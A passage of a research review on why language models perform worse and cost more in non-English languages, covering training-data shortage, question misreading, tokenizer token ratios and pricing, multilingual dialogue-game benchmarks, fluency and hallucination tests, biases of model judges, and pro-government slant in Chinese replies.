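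The evidence surveyed by Shani and colleagues supports a large role for design, but it does not rule out that some languages are inherently harder to model. The gaps shrink in these studies but do not always disappear, and the survey does not estimate how much remains. Most of the studies measure how well a model predicts text, which is an imperfect guide to how well it answers questions. The survey also notes that research has covered few of the languages with the least text.

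*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion with 774 training runs on models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. When the researchers trained separate models on English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili, prediction error fell at nearly the same rate in each language as the models and training data grew. Extra text therefore seems to help about as much in Swahili as in English, though their errors could still differ by a constant amount. In Hindi and Swahili, progress slowed at the largest scales because the researchers ran out of new text and had to repeat what they had.

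### More languages and more English in the training data

Another explanation, called the curse of multilinguality, is that languages compete for a model's limited capacity, so performance in each one drops as developers add more. Longpre and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by varying the number of languages and giving each an equal share of the text. To cover four times as many languages without a loss in any, a developer would need a model with 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language would need 32% less text than before, because the model also learns from the other languages.

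The competition is therefore mild and depends on which languages are combined. Languages interfered with each other less when they shared a script. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, more than any other language.

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether English text harms performance in other languages. They trained models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages and varied the share of English from 0% to 100%. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, prediction error in the other languages stayed about the same until English made up roughly 40% of the text, and then rose. In a second set of experiments, they kept 90 billion tokens in the other languages and added English on top. This did not harm performance in the other languages, even when English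 made up 60% of the text. English seems to do harm only when it replaces text in other languages.

Foroutan and colleagues also increased the number of languages from 25 to 400, with English fixed at 40 billion tokens. The results depended on how they divided up the rest:

| | English error, 25 languages | English error, 400 languages | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares as found on the web | 2.678 | 2.678 | stable |
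| Larger shares for small languages | 2.675 | 2.707 | error up by as much as 0.1 |

They blame the increases on the models' limited capacity and on the poor quality of much web text in rare languages, which the models saw more often when these languages got a larger share. They recommend collecting and cleaning text in these languages instead of limiting the number of languages.

This study addressed a different question from that of Longpre and colleagues, although its results seem more optimistic. When languages are sampled according to their share of web text, the last few hundred add so little text that they can hardly affect performance in the others. For the same reason, the model probably learns little of them. It could be accurately described as supporting 400 languages and still be of almost no use to speakers of those with the least text.

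Both teams used models far smaller than the leading ones and measured performance mainly by prediction error. Their results indicate that a shortage of good text is a likely cause of the gap. They don't show how many more exam questions a leading model would get right in Yoruba if its developer doubled its Yoruba training text.

### Misunderstanding the question

A model may fail a Swahili arithmetic problem because it misreads the Swahili or because it reasons badly after reading it correctly. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) separated these two causes using models that write out their reasoning in English before answering, whatever the language of the question. The researchers began this reasoning with a sentence that stated the problem in English, taken from the test's English version, and let the model continue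 from there. This should help much more if the model had misread the question than if it had reasoned badly.

The table gives the results of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on the 125 easiest problems in PolyMath. It includes a separate run in which GPT-4.1 translated the question into English.

| Correct answers (%) | English | German | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 96.5 | 88.0 | 69.9 | 29.3 |
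| With GPT-4.1's translation | 96.0 | 88.3 | 80.5 | 85.3 |
| With the test's English version | 95.2 | 89.6 | 87.7 | 88.0 |

With the English version, the Swahili score tripled. Kang and colleagues also checked for mistakes in the final reply by taking the answer from the reasoning instead. By their method, misunderstanding accounts for 58.6 points (87%) of the 67.2-point gap between Swahili and English, and mistakes in the final reply account for 2.3. They assign the remaining 6.4 points to reasoning, although this is only what the other two causes leave unexplained.

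Errors in the Swahili translation are unlikely to explain this pattern. They could do so, because the English version would also correct them, but GPT-4.1 had only the Swahili text and its translations still raised the score to 85.3%. The Swahili questions must therefore have contained nearly all the necessary information, unless GPT-4.1 had memorised the English originals. In Telugu, its translations helped much less than the test's English version did, so the Telugu questions may have been faulty, or GPT-4.1 may have misread them.

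The result held for harder, competition-level problems, where the English version raised the model's Swahili score from 28.8% to 50.4%, close to its English score of 53.9%. In German, however, misunderstanding explained only about a fifth of the 8.5-point gap on the easiest problems. It also mattered less for GPT-OSS 20B on these problems. Across the ten languages, that model averaged 91% of its score in its best language without the English version and 94% with it.

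*The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) reports a similar pattern for models that reasoned in English on MGSM. Translation mistakes in the models' reasoning caused 77% of the wrong answers in low-resource languages and 30% in high-resource ones. GPT-4o mini labelled which errors were due to translation, so the exact shares depend on its labels.

Misreadings often leave traces, such as a remark in the reasoning that the question is confusing. Kang and colleagues trained a small program to detect misreadings and had GPT-4.1 translate only the questions the program flagged. Translating these questions, about a fifth of the total, raised the average score over ten languages from 81.1% to 88.0%. Translating all of the questions raised it to 89.4%. For a company with a small model, selective translation may be a cheaper way to narrow the gap than training a new model. The experiments covered only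 mathematics and science, where a short translation usually contains everything the model needs.

### Knowledge learned in one language

A model may also understand a factual question perfectly but lack the fact. Much knowledge is written down in only one language. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked whether models fail to carry such facts over to other languages or are just less sure of them there. For example, they asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash when Kreeda Bharti, an organisation with a Wikipedia article only in Hindi, was founded. The model gave the right year, 1992, in Hindi but was often wrong in Hebrew. The answers in other languages were spread around 1992, whereas they should have been random guesses if the fact were unavailable outside Hindi.

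Piratla and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each question ten times in each language. Single answers often differed between languages, but the difference shrank as the researchers combined more answers. For about 90% of the questions from single-language Wikipedia articles, the combined answers in the two languages were as similar as correct answers in different languages usually are. On a version of MMLU that mixes languages within a question, the figure was about 95%. The researchers conclude that most of the gap comes from inconsistent answers rather than missing knowledge. Combining answers raised the share of facts that models got right in both languages by up to 12 points.

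Two answers can agree and both be wrong, so the 90% does not mean that the models knew 90% of the facts. Most people also ask a question only once, so a Hebrew speaker can get the wrong year even when ten attempts would average out to the right one.

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from controlled training experiments. The researchers added invented facts to the training text of models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters, so they knew exactly how often each fact appeared in each language. Larger models shared somewhat more knowledge between languages, but most of the possible benefit was still missing at 7 billion parameters. In one test, the second language was a copy of English with a separate set of tokens. Larger models were no better than small ones at sharing facts between the two versions, and differences in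 grammar or meaning can't explain that failure because there were none.

The two studies are hard to compare directly because Piratla and colleagues tested much larger, finished models and could not control their training data. A fact from a Hindi Wikipedia article may also appear on an English web page, in which case the model didn't have to transfer it from Hindi to English. The other study ruled this out by using invented facts, but its models were far smaller than GPT-5. Adding invented facts to the training text of a leading model would show whether greater size and later training overcome the problem, but only the companies that build these models can do that.

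## Conversation tests and the cost of the same task

Most of the tests so far score a model's answer to a single question. People often talk to a chatbot over several turns, and models tend to do worse in these longer conversations. *TurnWise* (2026) isolates this weakness by comparing a model's reply at the end of a conversation with its reply to an equivalent single question. Tests that report only scores also miss that the same conversation can cost more in one language than in another.

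### Fourteen games in 30 languages

*Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, August 2026) reports both scores and prices for nine models that played 14 dialogue games in 30 languages, including all 24 official languages of the European Union. Each model played 400 games per language (380 in Chinese), for a total of about 108,000 games across all nine models.

In one of the games, Taboo, two copies of the same model play together. The first must describe a target word without using any word on a list of related words, and the second has to guess the target. A program passes on their messages, checks them against the rules and ends the game if a reply is not in the required form. In other games, the players haggle over items, explore a map or describe a picture for a partner to redraw. To judge success, the program only checks whether the players reach the goal, so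 nobody has to write correct answers in 30 languages.

The score is the percentage of games a model plays to the end, multiplied by the average quality of its play in those games. In Maltese, Claude Opus 4.8 finished 87.4% of its games with an average quality of 86.5 out of 100, for a score of 75.6. In English, it finished 94.1% with an average quality of 89.6, for a score of 84.4. About two thirds of the gap between the two scores comes from the model finishing fewer games in Maltese.

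| | English | Spanish | Maltese | Irish | Average of 30 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.8 | 85.2 | 92.0 | 84.9 | 88.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.4 | 70.0 | 75.6 | 76.3 | 78.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.6 | 62.0 | 45.4 | 40.5 | 62.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.8 | 57.8 | 64.3 | 37.8 | 58.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 68.2 | 56.2 | 32.7 | 30.4 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 50.6 | 52.9 | 34.2 | 16.9 | 50.3 |
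| Qwen3.6 35B | 55.6 | 44.4 | 40.1 | 32.4 | 46.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 54.6 | 45.1 | 12.3 | 19.3 | 40.5 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 21.4 | 17.0 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 16.0 |

The first two models are commercial and the other seven are open-weight. In every official EU language, both commercial models outscored all the open-weight ones. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model on average, scored 65.6 in English and 40.5 in Irish.

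The amount of web text in a language predicted the open-weight models' scores well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. For the two commercial models the correlation was close to zero (0.03 and 0.06), even though English has about 35 trillion words of collected web text and Irish and Maltese have fewer than two billion each.

### How far the results support parity

Hakimov and colleagues conclude that parity is achievable, but that developers can't reach it with public web text alone. GPT-5.4's almost equal scores in Maltese and English support the first claim. However, Opus 4.8 scored lower in Spanish than in Maltese, so its scores probably reflect more than its command of each language.

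The cause is almost certainly a fault in one game, Clean Up, in which two players work together to put objects in the right places. GPT-5.4 scored 99 or 100 in 28 of the languages but only 5 in Spanish and Portuguese, and no other model scored above 5 in either. GPT-5.4 played 99.8% of its Spanish games to the end, so the fault probably lies in how the Spanish version sets or scores the task.

The next table shows how much this matters. It uses plain averages of the published scores for each game, which differ slightly from the official scores above.

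| Average game score | English | Spanish | Maltese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, all 14 games | 91.9 | 85.2 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5.4, without Clean Up | 91.3 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Opus 4.8, all 14 games | 84.6 | 74.4 | 77.1 |
| Opus 4.8, without Clean Up | 83.5 | 80.0 | 75.5 |
| Opus 4.8, without Clean Up and Image Game | 86.8 | 80.7 | 74.1 |

Without Clean Up, GPT-5.4 does equally well in all three languages, and Opus does better in Spanish than in Maltese. The last row also leaves out the Image Game, in which one player tells the other how to fill in a grid, because its English version looks faulty too. Opus scored 45 in English but 92 in Maltese, and GLM-5.2 scored 38 in English but 96 in German. If these English scores are too low, Opus's gap between English and Maltese is closer to 13 points than to the official 9.

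GPT-5.4's Irish score has a similar problem. The model scored 3 in the Irish version of the Reference Game, where a player describes one item so that a partner can pick it out from several, while Opus scored 97. Over the other 13 games, GPT-5.4 averaged 90.5 in Irish and 91.3 in English. Hakimov and colleagues attribute a few near-zero results to the program misreading replies. Native speakers had checked the games in German, Russian, Chinese, Turkish, Greek and Hungarian, but not in Spanish, Portuguese, Irish or Maltese.

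The evidence for parity is therefore stronger than the published scores suggest for GPT-5.4, and weaker for Opus 4.8. But many of the games were too easy to reveal a gap in GPT-5.4, which scored at least 97 in English in eight of the 14. It scored lower in Maltese than in English in two harder word games, Taboo (82 against 95) and Codenames (71 against 86), where a player gives a one-word clue that links several words. It made up for this mainly in a map game, where it scored 85 in Maltese and 65 in English. Each model played only 20 games of Taboo and 35 of Codenames per language, in a single run, so these differences could be due to chance.

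The design may also favour the commercial models. GPT-5.2 translated the instructions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected them. Hakimov and colleagues used models from two companies so that one would catch the other's mistakes, and they did not test either model. But newer models from the same companies came first and second, and a model may more easily follow text written by its predecessor. The two players are also copies of the same model, so if GPT-5.4 used a Maltese word wrongly, its partner would probably understand it anyway, while a Maltese speaker might not.

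The second claim, about web text, is harder to test because the companies don't disclose their training data. The commercial models may have learned from better Maltese text, or learned more from the same text. Open models can also come close to parity in a small language: DeepSeek V4 Pro scored almost the same in Maltese as in English, although it did much worse in Irish.

### Tokens per word and tokens per sentence

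The price of a conversation depends on how many tokens its text needs. Hakimov and colleagues estimated this from fertility, the number of tokens per word. They found a fertility of about 1.4 for English and 2.6 to 3.1 for languages such as Finnish, Estonian and Maltese, and inferred that speakers of those languages pay roughly twice as much as English speakers for the same task.

Their own costs don't support this estimate. GPT-5.4's games cost 22% more in Finnish than in English, 26% more in Estonian and 34% more in Maltese. A likely reason is that one Finnish word often expresses what takes several words in English, so a Finnish text has fewer words. The games also contain grids and other symbols that need about the same number of tokens in any language.

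A better guide to price is the token ratio, which is the number of tokens in a sentence divided by the number in its English translation. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) introduced it as the "premium" in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*. With GPT-4's tokenizer, "Have a great day!" takes five tokens, the Portuguese "Tenha um ótimo dia!" takes eight and the Italian "Vi auguro una buona giornata!" takes nine, so the ratios are 1.6 and 1.8. Petrov and colleagues found ratios of up to 15 over about 2,000 FLORES sentences, with the highest for Shan, a language of Myanmar.

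In the same month, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) examined how this affected customers' costs in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* They compared 22 languages and found that some cost about five times as much as English. They used tokens per translated sentence instead of fertility, partly because many of the languages had no software for splitting text into words.

OpenAI's newer tokenizer, which it introduced with GPT-4o and also uses for GPT-5, has lowered most of these ratios, but not all.

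| Token ratio to English | GPT-4's tokenizer | GPT-4o's tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Marathi | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Odia | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| Santali | 12.8 | 13.7 |
| Yoruba | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Amharic | 10.0 | 6.8 |

The figures for the first four languages, all spoken in India, come from *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026), which used FLORES. Those for Yoruba and Amharic come from *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026), which used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so the two groups are only roughly comparable. Languages written in the Latin alphabet can also have high ratios. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Yoruba had the highest ratio of all the languages in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), which also covered Bengali, Hindi, Tamil and Arabic.

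Some people type Hindi in Latin letters. Arimbur and colleagues found that this romanised Hindi needed only 40% as many tokens as the same text in Devanagari with GPT-4's tokenizer. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, it needs 8% more tokens than the Devanagari text.

The token ratio, like the score ratio, can look good because the English figure is bad. Sarvam-1, a model for Indian languages, has a ratio of only 1.14 for Hindi, but its tokenizer uses 17% more tokens for English than GPT-4o's does. Measured against GPT-4o's English count, its Hindi ratio is 1.33.

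### The bill for one task

Suppose a conversation in English uses 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens, and the same conversation in the user's own language uses twice as many. GPT-5.4's list price in July 2026 was $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

| | English | Language with a token ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output tokens | 800 + 400 | 1,600 + 800 |
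| Price of one conversation | 0.80 cents | 1.60 cents |
| Price with a 1,000-token English instruction added | 1.05 cents | 1.85 cents |
| Conversations that fit into 120,000 tokens | 100 | 50 |

A business with 100,000 such conversations a month would pay $800 in English and $1,600 in the other language. Many companies' chatbots start every conversation with a fixed English instruction. Including one would shrink the difference from 100% to 76%, because the instruction costs the same in both cases.

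The last row concerns the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. At a ratio of 2, the window holds half as much content. This was a serious limit in 2023, when ChatGPT's window held 4,096 tokens. Ahia and colleagues found that most Telugu and Amharic items in a news-summarising test left no room for even one solved example. Such examples raised ChatGPT's scores in most of the languages where they fit. Windows are now much larger, so the ratio matters mainly for long documents and conversations. Limits on reply length have the same effect. Hakimov and colleagues allowed 500 tokens per turn in most games, which is less text in Greek than in English.

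Someone who can choose between models may save much more by switching than the extra tokens for their language cost. Arimbur and colleagues calculated the monthly bill for an imaginary customer-support chatbot at November 2026 prices. With GPT-4o it came to about 57,000 rupees in English, 103,000 in Marathi and 284,000 in Odia. With Sarvam 105B, an Indian model, even the Odia version cost about 5,000. They didn't compare the quality of the answers, so the cheaper service may also be worse.

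The costs in the game study are more realistic because they include everything the models read and wrote. Across all models and languages, the median non-English language cost 31% more than English and scored 10% lower. For Irish, the median cost was 2.2 times that of English, and the median score was 58% of the English score.

The two Irish medians come from different models. GPT-5.4 had the median cost and kept 92% of its English score, so its users paid much more for nearly the same result. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 each kept 58%, at 1.9 and 2.7 times the English cost. Mistral Large 3 cost slightly less in Irish than in English, but only because it left more than half of its Irish games unfinished.

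Tokenizers can't explain all of these differences. Opus 4.8's games cost $85 in Lithuanian and $40 in Latvian, although both languages have high fertility. The models may have written longer replies in Lithuanian or needed more turns, and a faulty translation could cause either. Hakimov and colleagues also report that Gemma 4 gave better value in twelve languages than in English. Portuguese and Spanish ranked highest, but they are also the two languages in which the Clean Up game was faulty. If that game ended early, the apparent savings come partly from the fault.

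### Tokenizers that aim for equal counts

Ordinary byte-pair encoding chooses each merge by counting pairs in the whole training text, which favours languages with a lot of text. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) changes how each merge is chosen. The program first uses translated sentences to find the language that is currently compressed least, then merges the most common pair in that language's text. The finished tokenizer works the same way as an ordinary one.

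In a test on 30 languages, this method lowered the Gini coefficient of the token counts from 0.064 to 0.007 and hardly changed the total number of tokens. Foroutan and colleagues then trained models with 3 billion parameters to see whether the new tokenizer affected scores on 12 benchmarks. They used a milder version of the method, which makes the first half of the merges in the ordinary way. Scores were higher than with an ordinary tokenizer in 14 languages, lower in six and the same in two, but most of the differences were within the standard error.

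Foroutan and colleagues meant this only to check that equal token counts do no harm. The models were so weak that the experiment could hardly have shown a benefit. In Bengali and Tamil, the model with the ordinary tokenizer scored about the same as random guessing.

In *Equity with Efficiency* (June 2026), Lee, Qorib and colleagues compared four methods by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters for each, using the same text in 11 languages, mostly from Southeast Asia. The first two methods were ordinary byte-pair encoding and the parity-aware version. The third, MYTE, gives short codes to meaningful parts of words, such as stems and endings. The fourth, the Byte Latent Transformer, has no fixed vocabulary and groups bytes according to how hard the next one is to predict.

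| | Ordinary | Parity-aware | MYTE | Byte Latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of token counts | 0.220 | 0.028 | 0.086 | 0.212 |
| Completing English sentences (HellaSwag) | 54.4 | 53.2 | 44.5 | 44.8 |
| Sentence understanding (XNLI) | 40.6 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 36.3 |
| Common sense (XCOPA) | 61.0 | 58.7 | 54.9 | 53.3 |
| Choosing a story's ending (XStoryCloze) | 57.2 | 56.7 | 50.6 | 56.5 |
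| Translation from English (BLEU) | 13.4 | 11.4 | 14.8 | 10.8 |
| Translation into English (BLEU) | 12.8 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 11.7 |

The parity-aware tokenizer had by far the most equal token counts but scored slightly below the ordinary one on every test in the table. MYTE did best on XNLI and translation, but it turned the training text into 269 billion tokens, compared with 72 billion for the ordinary tokenizer, and training took more than four times as long. Part of MYTE's equality comes from using more tokens for English too, which is close to levelling down.

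Lee and colleagues recommend the parity-aware method as a default for Southeast Asian languages because it equalises costs and loses little performance on most tasks. That seems reasonable if the aim is fairer prices, but neither experiment suggests that equal token counts improve a model's answers in the languages that used to need more tokens. Both experiments used small models, and the results could differ for a leading model trained for much longer.

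Some of the inequality in token counts may remain even when languages don't compete for space in a shared vocabulary. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* describes about 7,000 tokenizers, each trained on only one of 97 languages. Token counts still differed between languages. Vocabulary size and the rules for splitting text before merging affected the differences, and choosing a suitable vocabulary size for each language reduced them considerably.

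### What equal token counts miss

Three of the open-weight models in the game study share one tokenizer, so they split a Maltese sentence into the same number of tokens. Yet Nemotron 3 Ultra kept 48% of its English score in Maltese, Mistral Large 3 kept 23% and Apertus kept 11%. The differences must come from something other than the tokenizer, such as training data or model size.

*Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks* (Kanjirangat, Samardžić and colleagues, 2025) shows that the token ratio also matters more for some tasks than for others. It compares the ratio with information parity, which is a model's total prediction error on an English text divided by its total error on the same text in another language or dialect. A low value means that the model predicts the other version less well, however many tokens that version has.

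They trained three small models on three tasks. In the first, the model had to find the words in a passage that answer a question. The two better models, mBERT and Phi-3.5-mini, did worse in varieties with high token ratios, perhaps because finding an answer depends on exact word boundaries. The second task was to identify the topic of a text. Information parity predicted performance on this task better than token ratios did, which makes sense if the topic depends more on meaning than on spelling.

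The third task was to identify the dialect, such as a variety of Arabic or Swiss German. mBERT and Phi-3.5-mini did better when the tokenizer cut the text into more pieces. Dialects often differ in small details of spelling, and Kanjirangat and colleagues suggest that these details stand out more as separate tokens. A model can use these details without understanding the words they appear in.

The third model, Llama 3.2, showed the opposite pattern on dialect identification, but it did so badly on most of the datasets that it may not have learned the task. All three models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and correlations alone can't prove that the tokenizer caused the differences. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical models with different tokenizers, as Lee and colleagues did, and comparing their scores on dialects.

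## Differences in what models write: fluency, facts and viewpoint

A program can mark an exam answer or check whether two players guessed the target word. But people also ask chatbots for things that have no single right answer, such as a letter to a landlord or advice about a new job. Two replies to such a request can differ in ways that a right-or-wrong score misses. One may be in the wrong language, sound like a translation, contain an invented date or take a different side. Finding these differences requires reading the replies in each language, and researchers increasingly use another model to do this.

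### Replies in the wrong language

Language confusion is when a model replies in a language the user didn't want. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) describes a common test for it that covers 15 languages. Each prompt is either written in the language of the expected reply or written in English and asks for a reply in another language. A program identifies the language of each line, and a reply passes only if every line is in the right language.

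The error rate depends heavily on the measure. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) also measures confusion by token, by the average share of wrong lines and by the reply as a whole. A ten-line Hindi reply with one line in English would fail the strict test, be 10% wrong by the average over lines, and probably count as correct if the program labels the whole text at once. The token measure identifies the script of the characters, so it would detect English words in a Hindi reply but not in a Yoruba one.

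Stray characters are rare in the leading models. On a translation test built from FLORES, *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) found misplaced Latin letters in 0.35% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4, 0.50% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.67% from GPT-5. For the open-weight model Qwen3-235B, the figure was 5.07%.

### How natural the text sounds

A reply in the right language can still sound foreign. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish models, recommends that native speakers evaluate such models because they notice text that is grammatical but unnatural.

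Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) collected 81,014 annotations from native speakers of 47 language varieties for *MENLO*. Native speakers translated the prompts and adapted them to each place, for example by naming a local holiday. Models including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick wrote two replies to each prompt, and at least three people graded each pair from 1 to 5. The replies averaged 4.01 for fluency, 3.89 for fit with local manners and expressions, 3.82 for local facts and 3.48 for general tone.

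Raters in the same language agreed closely. Their grades are still a poor basis for comparing languages, because Japanese and Brazilian raters read different replies and one group may grade more strictly. Comparing two models in the same language avoids this problem.

*The Invisible Gap* (2026) makes such a comparison for Hindi, Telugu and Kannada typed in Latin letters. Native speakers rated 72 replies on a scale up to 12. GPT-5.5 averaged 10.73 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 9.30, mainly because Opus sounded less natural and more often used the wrong level of formality. The two models had scored nearly the same on an automatic measure of similarity. A Kannada reply that a native speaker described as "almost English" would also have received almost full marks on that measure. With so few replies, the exact difference between the models is uncertain, but the native speakers clearly noticed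 faults that the automatic measure missed.

Using Latin letters instead of a language's native script may itself lower the quality of what models write. For *IndicTalk* (2026), graduate students rated generated conversations in nine Indian languages, ten in each script. The average rating was about 3.9 out of 5 in the native scripts and 3.4 in Latin letters. Kannada's rating fell most, from 4.3 to 3.0, while Hindi's rose from 4.0 to 4.4. A test that uses only native scripts would miss this difference.

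A model that writes fluently may still be bad at spotting errors. For *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had linguists write 100 sentences in each of 30 languages, half of them with a grammatical error. One Finnish sentence has *Thaimaaseen* for "to Thailand" instead of *Thaimaahan*. The best of 53 models had a correlation of only 0.36 with the right answers, so it judged at most 68% of the sentences correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the models' mistakes were accepting sentences that contained errors. The linguists had chosen sentences that fooled several weaker models, so the result exaggerates how often models miss everyday errors, but it is still a reason to doubt models as judges of fluency.

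### Invented facts

Models sometimes state invented facts, which researchers call hallucinations. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, trained programs to detect them and tested five open-weight models in English, Danish, German and Icelandic. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had its highest rate in Icelandic, where up to 60% of its answers contained at least one hallucination. Larger models generally hallucinated less, but still did so more often in the languages with less text.

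These rates depend on how well the detector works in each language. *Halluverse-M^3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models find invented facts in English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish texts. The models did best in English and worst in Hindi. Suppose that 20% of a chatbot's English answers and 30% of its Hindi answers contain invented facts. A detector that finds 90% of those answers in English and 60% in Hindi would report a rate of 18% for both languages.

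Refusals complicate the comparison further. *FactNet* (2026) sorts answers into correct, invented and refused, and excludes refusals from the invention rate. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions in English and invents 18 of those answers, and answers 40 of 100 in Icelandic and invents eight, its invention rate is 20% in both languages. The Icelandic user gets fewer false answers but also less than half as many correct ones (32 against 72), so a fair report needs the figures for correct, invented and refused answers.

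### Models as judges

A model judge is a model that researchers instruct to grade another model's replies. Model judges are cheap and fast, and qualified human raters are hard to find for many languages. But the judge is often least proficient in those same languages.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used such judges in multilingual or low-resource work. In 23, researchers had checked the judge against people or known answers in at least one language, sometimes only English. Eight had no check, and three of those used the judge on low-resource languages. The survey also cites a 2025 study by Fu and Liu of how consistently judges decide across 25 languages. Consistency averaged about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and was particularly poor in low-resource languages. Larger judges were not reliably better.

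How well model judges agree with people also varies by language. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash graded translations that native speakers had also rated. The two sets of grades correlated above 0.86 in French and Indonesian, but only moderately, from 0.73 upwards, in Khmer, Javanese and Ukrainian. In *MENLO*, GPT-4.1 agreed with people on which of two replies was better, or that they were equal, in 42% of cases when it graded the replies separately and 59% when it graded them together. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a judge that agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But when they used such a judge to improve a small model, the improvement was 0.6 points larger in model judges' scores than in human ratings.

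Random disagreement makes a measured gap less certain, while a bias towards one language changes its size. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges the same questions and replies in 23 languages, using professional translations. The judges that graded from 1 to 5 gave some languages about 0.4 to 0.5 points more than others for the same content. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, and French, Italian and Spanish were near the bottom. Translation mistakes would normally lower a score, so they probably don't explain the high grades. The judges tended to grade more generously when a text was harder for them to predict, but this explained only part of the effect.

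The table uses invented scores to show how a bias of 0.4 points would affect the results for a chatbot that is slightly worse in Hindi than in English.

| Grade from 1 to 5 | English | Hindi | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent human readers | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Judge that is too generous in Hindi | 4.0 | 4.0 | none |
| Judge that is too strict in Hindi | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

The usual check on a judge is whether it prefers the better of two replies. This can't reveal this bias, because both replies are in the same language and get the same bonus. One judge picked the better reply in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones, but with a single pass mark for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English replies and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. If a company used this judge to filter harmful text, more of it would get through in Ukrainian. *BabelJudge* (2026) tests judges without human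 raters by checking whether they prefer a good reply to a deliberately damaged copy. This makes it possible to check judges in many more languages, but the test also compares pairs, so it would miss a bonus that both replies receive.

Other judges are biased against low-resource languages. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven models choose between a right and a wrong exam answer. When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. When the question and only one answer were in English, most judges favoured the English answer whether or not it was right. A company that used such a judge to compare its English and Yoruba replies could find a gap that doesn't exist.

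*AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) also found a judge that was too strict. Native speakers of ten African languages mostly graded language lessons higher than GPT-5.2 did, with larger disagreements in Yoruba and Zulu. The direction of the bias depends on the judge and the task, so correcting for it requires some human grades in each language.

Burkert and colleagues avoided judging text in the low-resource language directly. A model translates an English text into a language such as Fijian and back, and three judges compare the two English versions. Translation quality correlated strongly (0.86) with the logarithm of the amount of web text in each language. But the method doesn't show whether the Fijian was any good. A model that left half the words in English could score well, because those words would come back unchanged.

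### The same question about China in two languages

Even accurate and fluent replies can differ in viewpoint. For *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics in Chinese and in English. They translated each pair of replies into one language and removed the labels. Nine research assistants then judged which reply was more favourable to the Chinese government, and they chose the reply to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, so the Chinese replies were not more positive in general.

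The researchers found a likely cause in the training data. In the Chinese part of a large public training set, 3.1 million documents shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. These made up 1.64% of the Chinese documents, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

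They then trained an open-weight model, Llama 2 13B, on more Chinese text. After it was trained on 6,400 scripted news articles, its replies in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect, so some of the difference between the languages may come from what Chinese speakers write of their own accord. The experiment shows a plausible cause of the difference in commercial models but can't prove it, because the companies behind them don't disclose their training data.

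The pattern extends beyond China. A study of 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language, compared models' answers about the government in that language with their answers in English. Relative to English, the answers in the main language were more favourable in countries with less press freedom. Language models graded the answers, so a bias in how they grade different languages could have affected the results. But that bias would have to vary with press freedom to explain the whole pattern, and the results were similar when the researchers replaced English with Chinese or Spanish.

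The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated several of the tests on current models, and all of them were still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro was strongly favourable in both languages. Someone who looked only at the difference between languages could overlook this model, even though its English users would get the most slanted answers.

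### Claude's values in 20 languages

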